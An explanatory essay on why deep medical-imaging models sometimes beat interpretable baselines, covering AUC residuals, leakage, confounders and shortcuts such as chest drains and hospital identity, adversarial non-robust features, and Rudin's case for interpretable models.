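# Shortcut signals behind deep models' advantage over interpretable baselines

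## What extra accuracy is and where it can come from

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses examples to train a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, to predict an outcome. In medicine, these networks use X-rays, scans and whole hospital records, and they often predict diagnoses and deaths better than the short formulas doctors use, which rely on a handful of facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking. Nobody can read a network with millions of adjustable numbers line by line, as they can a short formula, so when the network predicts better, the reason is an open question. It may be using something real about the disease that no textbook mentions, but it may also be using clues to which hospital took the image.

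### How the two kinds of model work

A computer stores a grey-scale X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional neural network, long the standard deep model for images, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. The filter might have nine weights in a three-by-three square. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, the sum is zero over an evenly grey patch. Where the left column covers pixels of brightness 10 and the right column covers pixels of brightness 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The sums form a new grid, with high values where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

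A layer has dozens or more of these filters, and the next layer's filters run over the maps they produce. Edges combine into curves, and curves into larger shapes such as the outline of a heart. Between layers, the network typically sets negative sums to zero and shrinks the maps. The last layer weights the remaining values and combines them into one number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of pneumonia.

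The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The network processes an image, and an algorithm compares its output with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over many thousands of images. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that developers used to put their assumptions on record by writing code for each feature they thought relevant. With training, that record is lost, because the network infers relevance from the training examples and can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error.

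An interpretable baseline is a simple model whose inputs and weights a person can read. Some are checklists. CURB-65, which hospitals use to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Others are logistic regressions, which multiply each fact $x$ by a weight $w$, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability $p$:

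$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

A weight of 0.7 on smoking means that smoking about doubles the odds of the outcome when the other facts stay the same. A doctor who finds that implausible can dispute it.

### Measuring the difference

Researchers usually compare the two models by their AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sick patients a model catches against the share of healthy ones it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an easier explanation. If every patient who had the event is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the patient who had it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

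Here are five invented pneumonia patients, two of whom died. A network scored their X-rays, and a doctor filled in a five-point checklist for each.

| Patient | Outcome | Network's score | Checklist points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 0.90 | 4 |
| B | died | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | lived | 0.60 | 2 |
| D | lived | 0.30 | 1 |
| E | lived | 0.10 | 0 |

Two deaths and three survivors make six pairs. The network ranks A above all three survivors and B above D and E, but puts B below C. It therefore gets five of the six pairs right, an AUC of 0.83. The checklist also gets A's three pairs right. It ranks B above E, below C and level with D. A tie counts as half, so the checklist scores 4.5 out of six, an AUC of 0.75.

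AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although a patient at very high risk would then appear to be at almost no risk. They also argue that no AUC threshold can establish that a model is useful, because AUC doesn't account for the consequences of each kind of mistake.

The residual is the deep model's AUC minus that of the best interpretable baseline on the same task and test data. For the five patients it is 0.83 − 0.75, or 0.08. Suppose patient B was breathing 29 times a minute and patient D 14 times. CURB-65 adds a point for fast breathing only at 30 or above, so both score zero on that item. If the baseline used the breathing rate itself instead of the yes-or-no item, B would rank above D. The baseline would then rank five of the six pairs correctly, the same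 as the network, and the residual would be zero even though the network and the patients had not changed.

So that definition depends heavily on having the best baseline, and nobody can prove that they have found it. Sampling error aside, a published residual is an upper limit, because a better simple model would shrink it.

AuntMinnie's *Deep learning enhances breast cancer risk assessment*, a report from a radiology news site, gives the AUCs of four models that predict which women will develop breast cancer. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, an established risk formula, reached 0.62, a logistic regression on traditional risk factors reached 0.67, a deep model that used only the mammogram reached 0.68, and a hybrid of mammogram and risk factors reached 0.70. The residual of the mammogram-only model is therefore 0.06 if Tyrer-Cuzick is the baseline, but 0.01 if the logistic regression is. Differences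 this small can also arise from chance in which patients are sampled. When Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian cancer model on 894 women, for example, its AUC was 0.91 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. Some of this sampling error cancels when two models score the same patients, but it still takes a very large test set to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from chance.

The baseline can also be less accurate because it has less data. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) predicted deaths in two American hospitals from data available 24 hours after admission. Their deep model reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93, and the comparison model, a logistic regression, reached 0.85 and 0.86. The residuals, 0.10 and 0.07, are large for this field. However, the regression had 28 inputs (four vital signs and 24 common laboratory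 tests), while the deep model had the patient's entire record, which averaged more than 137,000 items at admission.

For example, one patient in that study was a woman with metastatic breast cancer who died ten days after admission. The deep model had put her risk of death at 19.9%, and the regression had put it at 9.3%. In versions of the network that the team built for illustration, the items with the most weight included notes about cancerous fluid around her lungs, the trade name of a small chest tube, and the nurses' rating of her risk of pressure sores. Hospital staff had recorded all of this, but the regression had no inputs for it. A longer regression might have. The 0.10 advantage therefore combines the effects of more information and a more flexible model, and the study was not designed to separate them.

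### Four places a residual can come from

The simplest source of extra accuracy is a weak baseline, one that omits known concepts or measures them badly. For example, a lung cancer formula might record smoking only as yes or no, while a network reads chest scans. Smoking two packs a day for forty years leaves damage that smoking on weekends for three years does not, and the network can grade that damage. The network would then beat the formula, but its whole advantage would come from measuring a known risk factor more precisely.

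Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or testing but would not be available in real use. Suppose a hospital wants to flag pneumonia at admission, but the test files include antibiotic orders from the following morning. A model that relies on those orders will score well in testing and do worse on the ward, where the orders don't exist yet. Researchers have sorted leakage into eight types, some harder to spot than this one. For example, if the same patient has one X-ray in the training data and another in the test data, the network can score well by recognising the patient's rib cage. When Rajkomar and colleagues predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, they guarded against leakage of later information by withholding the current stay's billing codes, which hospitals typically produce after the patient has gone home.

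A confounder is a variable linked to both the input and the outcome that makes the two look more directly related than they are. A shortcut is a cue that a model uses because it predicts the label in the data at hand, although it is not the evidence the task is about. The two often occur together. For example, two heart clinics might pool their X-rays, where one clinic takes the severe cases and its machine leaves a grey border on every image. The clinic is the confounder because it is linked to both the border and the disease, and the border is the shortcut. A network that detects the border can separate most of the sick patients from most of the healthy ones without using any information about the heart. Something similar happened in a 2018 study of pneumonia in three hospital systems.

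Many machine learning papers also call the border a "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to clarify the terminology, advises against this and reserves the word for its causal meaning, a common cause of two things that then appear together. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw the causal diagram for medical images. A confounder affects both the disease and another trait, the image shows signs of both, and the network can use the trait to predict the disease. In one of their datasets, the disease is fluid around the lungs and the trait is the patient's sex.

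The remaining source is an unnamed signal, a real, lasting pattern that predicts the outcome and for which people had no established concept. Suppose a network predicts hip fractures from wrist X-rays, and its advantage comes from a slight irregularity in the grain of the bone that radiologists have no word for. If the irregularity predicts fractures among patients of the same age, sex and bone density, in other countries and on other X-ray machines, and still does so ten years later, it would be a new discovery about fracture risk.

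AUC alone is not enough to distinguish these four sources. A residual of 0.08 could come from crude smoking data, the next morning's antibiotics, a grey border or the grain of a wrist bone, and can easily come from several at once. It also can't be divided neatly among them, because cues overlap and the gain from each depends on which others the model already has.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the account of shortcuts that most later work starts from. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as real-world use. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.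 The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance falls to chance when position no longer predicts shape, because it had learned to classify by position alone.

Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in nested groups. The widest contains every possible rule, even useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel". The next contains the rules that fit the training data, some of which only memorise it. Within that, a smaller group also works on new data from the same source. For stars and moons, this group includes judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. The innermost group contains the intended solution, here shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

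Training rewards low error and has no built-in preference for the innermost group. Often the easiest rule is the first to reach low error. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) tracked this on handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the right answer. The network learned the colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit itself became the dominant signal only later.

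The 2020 account is weakened by its reliance on the word "intended", since Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". It is clear in the example of stars and moons, but the 2024 survey on shortcuts and confounders uses photographs of land birds and water birds to show that it can depend on the task. The lake behind a bird is a distraction if the task is to classify the bird by its own features, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the lake is the evidence and the bird's features are the distraction.

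In medicine, whether a cue counts as a shortcut can depend on what the prediction is for, even when the data and the AUC are the same. *Impact of novel aggregation methods for flexible, time-sensitive EHR prediction* (2019) describes a model that predicts deaths in hospital from electronic records, with an AUC of 0.88. The model's weights linked a documented visit by the priest, among other entries, to death. For a manager who wants to know how many intensive care beds will be free on a given day, the visit is excellent evidence, and will remain so as long as dying patients ask for a priest. For a doctor who wants an early warning, it is close to worthless, because someone on the ward already expected the patient to die.

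The 2020 scheme has a second gap, which matters more for the question of hidden insight. It combines two tests, whether people intended the rule and whether the rule transfers to new conditions, on the assumption that they give the same answer. With an unnamed signal they give different answers, because nobody can intend a rule based on a pattern nobody knew about, yet the rule transfers. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want to improve on human performance, so agreement with the human rule is not always the goal. But their taxonomy has no obvious place for a rule that transfers without being intended.

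Researchers have not settled what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers for the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could give more than one. In 44% of the papers, a reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data. In 36% it was that the correlation was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not have used it. Only 4% used "spurious" in its statistical sense, to mean that the correlation is not causal.

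One way out is to drop intention altogether. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with the automatic choice of algorithms and has nothing to do with medicine, divides a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer $y$ that the core part lacks. In deployment, meaning real use, it carries none:

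$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for independence, and the bar means "once the core part is known". A model takes a shortcut when it relies on the spurious part. This definition is clear and classifies the unnamed signal correctly. But it requires someone to say where the model will be deployed, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. They add that no rule can hold under every conceivable set of conditions, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make every correlation spurious.

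Li and colleagues, who also complain that the field has no agreed formal definition, instead define the core feature as one that matches the correct label in every case. This definition suits coloured digits, but it's hard to see what it could refer to in medicine, where no feature of an X-ray determines who will be alive in five years.

In practice, judging a residual means asking whether the cue would still predict the outcome where the model will be used, and whether it gives the user information they didn't already have. The grey border would not predict the outcome there. The priest would, but it gives the doctor no new information.

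### Internal and external tests

Researchers normally test a model on cases that were not used to train it. An internal test uses cases from the same hospitals as the training data, usually chosen by a random split. An external test uses cases from hospitals that contributed no training data. Van Calster and colleagues define external validation somewhat more broadly, to include tests on cases from a later period or a different kind of clinic.

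An internal test can detect memorisation but not a model's reliance on the grey border. Suppose each of the two heart clinics supplies half of the images, and 80% of patients at the clinic with the old machine have heart failure, compared with 20% at the other. Then 80% of all sick patients have a border on their image, as do 20% of healthy ones. If sick and healthy patients are paired at random, a model that detects only the border ranks 64% of the pairs correctly, because only the sick patient has the border. In another 32%, both patients have it or neither does, so the model ties them. Ties count as half, so the model's AUC on the internal test is 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80.

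A test set made from a random tenth of the images contains the same two clinics in the same proportions with the same border, so apart from chance its AUC is also 0.80. A random split copies every accidental correlation from the training data into the test data. Enlarging the dataset only makes the 0.80 more precise. Geirhos and colleagues say that the three rules in the stars and moons example are impossible to tell apart as long as the test images come from the same source as the training images.

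At a third hospital, where no machine leaves a border, the border detector would give both members of every pair the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. Müller and Berens illustrate a worse case, in which a correlation in the training data reverses in the test data. If the healthier clinic were the one with the old machine, the border detector's AUC would be 0.20, well below chance. A model that used both the border and real information about the heart would score somewhere in between, and the drop from its internal score would roughly indicate how much it had relied on the border.

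Rajkomar and colleagues used data from two hospitals but did not test their models externally. They trained separate models for each hospital and tested them on a random tenth of that hospital's patients. Their results show that the method works at both hospitals, but they left to future research whether a model trained at one would keep its advantage at the other.

External tests can also mislead. A score can fall at a new hospital because the images are sharper or the mix of patients is different, even if the network uses no shortcut. A score can also hold up when the network does use one. The survey of shortcuts and confounders separates correlations created by how the data was collected, like a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds, from correlations that exist in the world, like water birds being on water. Other people's photographs will lack the signature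 but still show water birds on water, so an external test can catch a network that relies on the signature but may miss one that relies on the water. Similarly, if hospitals everywhere send their sickest patients to the same type of scanner, a network that recognises the scanner will pass an external test in most of them.

Even so, a residual should at least survive external testing, which most models still do not undergo. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that adapt foundation models, large networks with broad prior training that others can reuse, to medical images. They found 705 studies published or posted up to August 2026 and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

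## The argument from extra accuracy to hidden insight

When a deep model beats every formula doctors have, it is tempting to infer that it has found something doctors don't know. The inference needs four premises:

1. The deep model predicts better than the best model built from concepts people can name.
2. The gap is not an error of measurement.
3. The gap would persist where people intend to use the model.
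4. Whatever persists is evidence about the outcome itself.

According to the argument, if all four premises hold, the model uses a pattern that people have missed, and its opacity is worth accepting. Each premise can fail in a different way.

| Premise | What defeats it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best nameable model | A weak baseline | The formula records blood pressure only as high or normal, and the network loses its lead when the formula gets the actual reading |
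| No error of measurement | Chance, leakage or wrong labels | The network wins by five images out of 500 |
| Persists in use | A shortcut that exists only in the training data | The network recognises a hospital that had unusually many sick patients |
| Evidence about the outcome | A trace of what staff already knew or did | The network detects the treatment |

Chance is a bigger problem than most published results suggest. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones. Only 13% of the papers on classification (sorting images into categories such as sick and healthy) backed the claim with a significance test. The typical lead was 0.01 in accuracy and the typical test set had 500 images, so the winner got about five more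 images right. The team estimated the probability that each paper's winning method was really no better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers, and above 30% in 58% of them. Researchers would need at least eight times as many test images to establish a lead of 0.01.

The estimates depend on an assumption about how often two models get the same images right. Papers rarely report this figure, but the estimates changed little when the team varied it. The papers compared new methods with the previous best method, not with checklists, so the 86% does not estimate the share of residuals that are false. Still, a residual of 0.01 on 500 images would have the same problem.

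### Can a readable model catch up?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a prominent critic of the premise about the baseline. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about data made up of meaningful facts, such as ages, test results and criminal records. She argues that logistic regressions and short lists of rules usually do about as well as neural networks on such data once someone has prepared it carefully.

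One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a simple rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. But COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and it isn't a neural network. The example shows that a score with 130 inputs can predict no better than a rule with three, but it doesn't show that deep learning adds nothing.

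Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is more relevant. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But because people could read the simpler models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly.

Her explanation for such results is the Rashomon set, which is all the models that come close to the best accuracy on a given dataset. When an outcome depends partly on luck, no model can predict the luck, and many different models are about equally accurate. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric version of this argument, in which each possible model is a point and similar models are close together. If every complicated model has a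 simple one within a certain distance, then any ball of accurate models with a radius larger than that distance contains a simple one. Each additional separate ball of that size that fits in the Rashomon set therefore adds at least one simple, accurate model.

The argument depends on whether a simple formula can approximate the complex model. A straight line can closely approximate a curve that barely bends. But there may be no short formula that approximates a network that finds collapsed lungs in raw pixels, because nearly every pixel changes if the patient stands an inch to the left.

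The Rashomon set is also a reason to doubt that an accurate model has found an insight. If many models work differently but are equally accurate, we can't use accuracy to determine which of them, if any, describes the disease correctly. The statistician Leo Breiman made this point in 2001 with the example of two statisticians whose models fit the same data equally well but describe nature differently.

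Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, offer a more neutral account of when a trade-off appears. They treat interpretability as a restriction on the models that a training algorithm may choose from. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the permitted group of models, $R(h)$ is the error rate of the model that training produces, and $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest error rate in the group, then

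$$R(h) = \underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Restricting the group to readable models can't reduce the approximation error, because an algorithm that can choose any model can also choose the best readable one. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller group has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the best complex model would be wrong about 8% of patients and the best readable one about 11%. With few patients to learn from, training might add 7 points to the complex model's error and 2 to the readable one's, so the readable model would have the lower total error, 13% compared with 15%. With many more patients, training might add only 1 point to each, and the complex model would have the lower error, 9% compared with 12%.

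On this account, whether there is a trade-off has to be tested for each task. Later results are consistent with this. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that Rudin co-wrote, found no evidence of a general trade-off, but granted that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve per input reached 0.900. The gap of 0.017 is small, but the paper treats it as a real loss in performance and as evidence against Rudin's position.

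Raw images are the hardest case for Rudin. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) accepts that readable models are preferable for structured data with few variables, but replies that some of the most important medical uses of machine learning, including imaging, have relied on black boxes. Rudin had already acknowledged deep learning's large gains on images. Her answer was a network that classifies by comparison. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers in a new photograph to typical examples from its training images, then adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones her colleagues built them from. The comparisons make the reasoning easier to follow, but the viewer still has to work out what the matched patches have in common, which may be a texture that nobody has a word for.

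Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws a different boundary, based on whether the input determines the answer. Neural networks dominate on problems where it does, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Where the same input can lead to different outcomes, as in predicting which manholes will catch fire, she argues that neural networks can't do much better than simple models.

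Medical images can fall on either side of this boundary. An X-ray is nearly enough to determine whether a lung has collapsed, but not whether the patient will be alive in five years. Rudin's theory suggests that a simple model could predict survival well if someone first turned the pixels into meaningful facts. That person would have to know which facts to measure, so they would miss any signal that hasn't been named.

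Even if all four premises hold, they don't by themselves show that opacity is worth accepting. Rudin points out that a flexible enough transparent model might find the same "hidden pattern" as a black box. For instance, once researchers know that the grain of a wrist bone predicts fractures, they can measure the grain and add it to a formula. The black box would have been useful for finding the pattern, but doctors might no longer need it to make predictions.

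### The chest drain

The premise that what persists is evidence about the outcome is the easiest to overlook, because a cue can pass every ordinary test of accuracy without satisfying that premise. The best-known example involves pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Many of its pneumothorax images show patients who already had a drain.

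Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then checked all the collapsed lung cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

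These figures don't quite fit together. If the network ranked both groups against the same images of people without a pneumothorax, its overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, that average is 0.91, not 0.87. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used later drain labels, which show drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax cases in the collection's official test set. That is 63%, which would make the average 0.88. By either count, doctors had already treated most of the patients the network was supposed to find.

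A model can score highly by detecting only chest drains. Suppose 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, as do 5% of other patients, perhaps after surgery. By the same calculation as for the grey border, such a model would have an AUC of about 0.88 without using any information about the lungs. Among patients without a drain, its AUC would be 0.5. The real network had an AUC of 0.77 on the untreated cases, so it had evidently learned something about lungs as well.

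An external test could miss the problem, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a network for chest X-rays, on images from other collections. The network performed poorly on collapsed lungs without drains and notably better as the proportion of cases with drains rose. Its results without drains were poor for every size of collapse, which makes it less likely that these cases are harder only because the collapses are smaller.

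The drain therefore passes the test of persistence but is useless for diagnosis, because it shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. The network does worst on the untreated patients, who need it most. The drain would still be good evidence for a researcher counting past cases in an archive.

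A network's reliance on drains can also produce a gap that looks like a biological difference. Earlier work found that networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reported a highly significant gap in the original data, but it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted the data so that the same proportion of men and women had drains. Someone who saw only the original gap might have looked for its cause in male and female anatomy.

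Other teams have repeated the main result. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) compared cases with and without drains in ChestX-ray14 and in CheXpert, a separate collection of 224,314 images, and found the same pattern in both. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the 2019 figures using drain labels from an automatic detector.

Newer models that learn from images and text together also have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five detected pneumothorax better in cases with drains than in cases without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure designed for rare conditions. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance in the main test.

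Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained a simple classifier on top of one of these models, MedCLIP. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap is weak evidence of progress, because they also sorted the images without a pneumothorax by drain status. If each group's AUC compares only patients with the same drain status, the drain can't help separate sick patients from healthy ones. The sorting was also unreliable. When they checked five images by eye, they found drains in three that software had marked as drain-free.

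By late 2026, the drain had become a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method for reducing shortcuts, on training data where 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the labels on treated patients as a reason to repeat its main experiment on another dataset, where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

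### Patterns that people cannot see

Anyone who looks at the X-ray can see a chest drain and reject it as a cue. Other cues are invisible to people, who may dismiss a real pattern for that reason.

The main evidence comes from adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them, so that a photograph of a dog comes out as a cat. Many researchers had regarded them as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the tiny changes alter patterns that really do predict the label. With two categories coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ of an image $x$ useful if it agrees with the correct label on average. They call it robust if it still does after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$:

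$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \ \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 \ \text{(robust)}$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a change that nobody would notice.

To show that such features exist, the team started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

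In a harsher version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be relabeled as a cat and every cat as a ship. A network that learned the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a set of larger photographs drawn from ImageNet, networks trained on the two versions got 87.9% and 64.4% right, respectively.

So a cue is not necessarily spurious just because people cannot see it. The result also complicates Rudin's hope that readable models could find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

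But the test photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so a faint trace of how someone had selected or compressed them would also have been predictive in this test. The experiments support the claim that invisible patterns can be predictive, but they don't show whether those patterns would hold anywhere else.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to published comments on the paper and thanked the commentators for replicating and extending its results. One commentator, Eric Wallace, objected that the new network had learned indirectly from the first, which had trained on correct labels. The team accepted this but replied that the information could only have passed between the networks through the non-robust features.

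The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the debate had overlooked artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who doesn't know why will draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but understanding the effect makes it possible to measure the train's speed.

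Buckner's medical example is a heart trace that a computer rebuilds by adding up smooth waves. Wherever the original signal jumps, the rebuilt one overshoots. The overshoot marks the time of the jump accurately, so it could help to time heartbeats, but its height is wrong and could mislead someone setting a pacemaker's voltage. Whether an artefact counts as knowledge therefore depends on what people use it for and whether they know where it comes from. Buckner also warns against dismissing every inscrutable pattern as an artefact, since some birds see real colours in each other's plumage that most people can't.

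Later work has narrowed the 2019 claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied a stricter test of usefulness, whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone, and concluded that it can't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs in 2019, noting that Preetum Nakkiran had built some. Some adversarial examples therefore reveal predictive patterns and others don't, so researchers have to find out where each pattern comes from.

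To do so, Buckner first calls for a taxonomy of non-robust features and for research into which network designs and settings produce each kind. Buckner also suggests triangulation, or training many different models on the same data and placing more trust in features that recur across them. This can expose patterns created by only one kind of network. It would not have exposed the chest drain as a shortcut, because the drain is present in the X-ray, and convolutional networks and most of the image-text models appear to use it.

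## Hospital and scanner identity in medical images

Recognizing which hospital took an X-ray can raise a network's score as much as recognizing a chest drain, even though the hospital, unlike the drain, has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The best-known evidence comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks of the same design as CheXNet on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. They had 158,323 images: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) (the ChestX-ray14 collection), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the images at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

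The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No patient had images in both the training and the test data. The team used Indiana images only as an external test for the networks. The table gives the AUCs. Its last row is for a model that ranks patients only by how common pneumonia is at their hospital.

| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
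|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital name only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The pooled network's 0.931 is far above every other score in the table. But within Mount Sinai it was only 0.003 better than the network trained there alone, and within NIH it was 0.017 worse than the NIH network. Pooling had made the network much better only at ranking patients from different hospitals against each other.

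The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below 0.931 but about the same as its score within Mount Sinai. The 0.931 had overstated its ability from the start, so it's misleading to say that the network got worse in Indiana.

### What the hospital's name is worth

The hospital model's 0.861 follows from the pneumonia prevalence and size of the two test sets, by the same calculation as for the grey border. Mount Sinai's test set held 8,388 images at a prevalence of 34.2%, or about 2,869 with pneumonia and 5,519 without. NIH's held 22,062 images at 1.2%, or about 265 with pneumonia and 21,797 without. Mount Sinai therefore accounts for 91.5% of the positive cases, and NIH for 79.8% of the negative ones.

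In 73.0% of the pairs of a positive and a negative case (0.915 × 0.798), the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and the hospital model ranks them correctly. In 1.7% it is the other way round, and the model gets them wrong. In the remaining 25.3%, both come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.730 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.253 \approx 0.857$$

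The published 0.861 is slightly higher because pneumonia was a little more common in the Mount Sinai test images (about 35.8%, based on the study's accuracy figures) than in the whole collection. The sum simplifies to the average of the two shares, (0.915 + 0.798) / 2, so it is easy to repeat for other hospitals.

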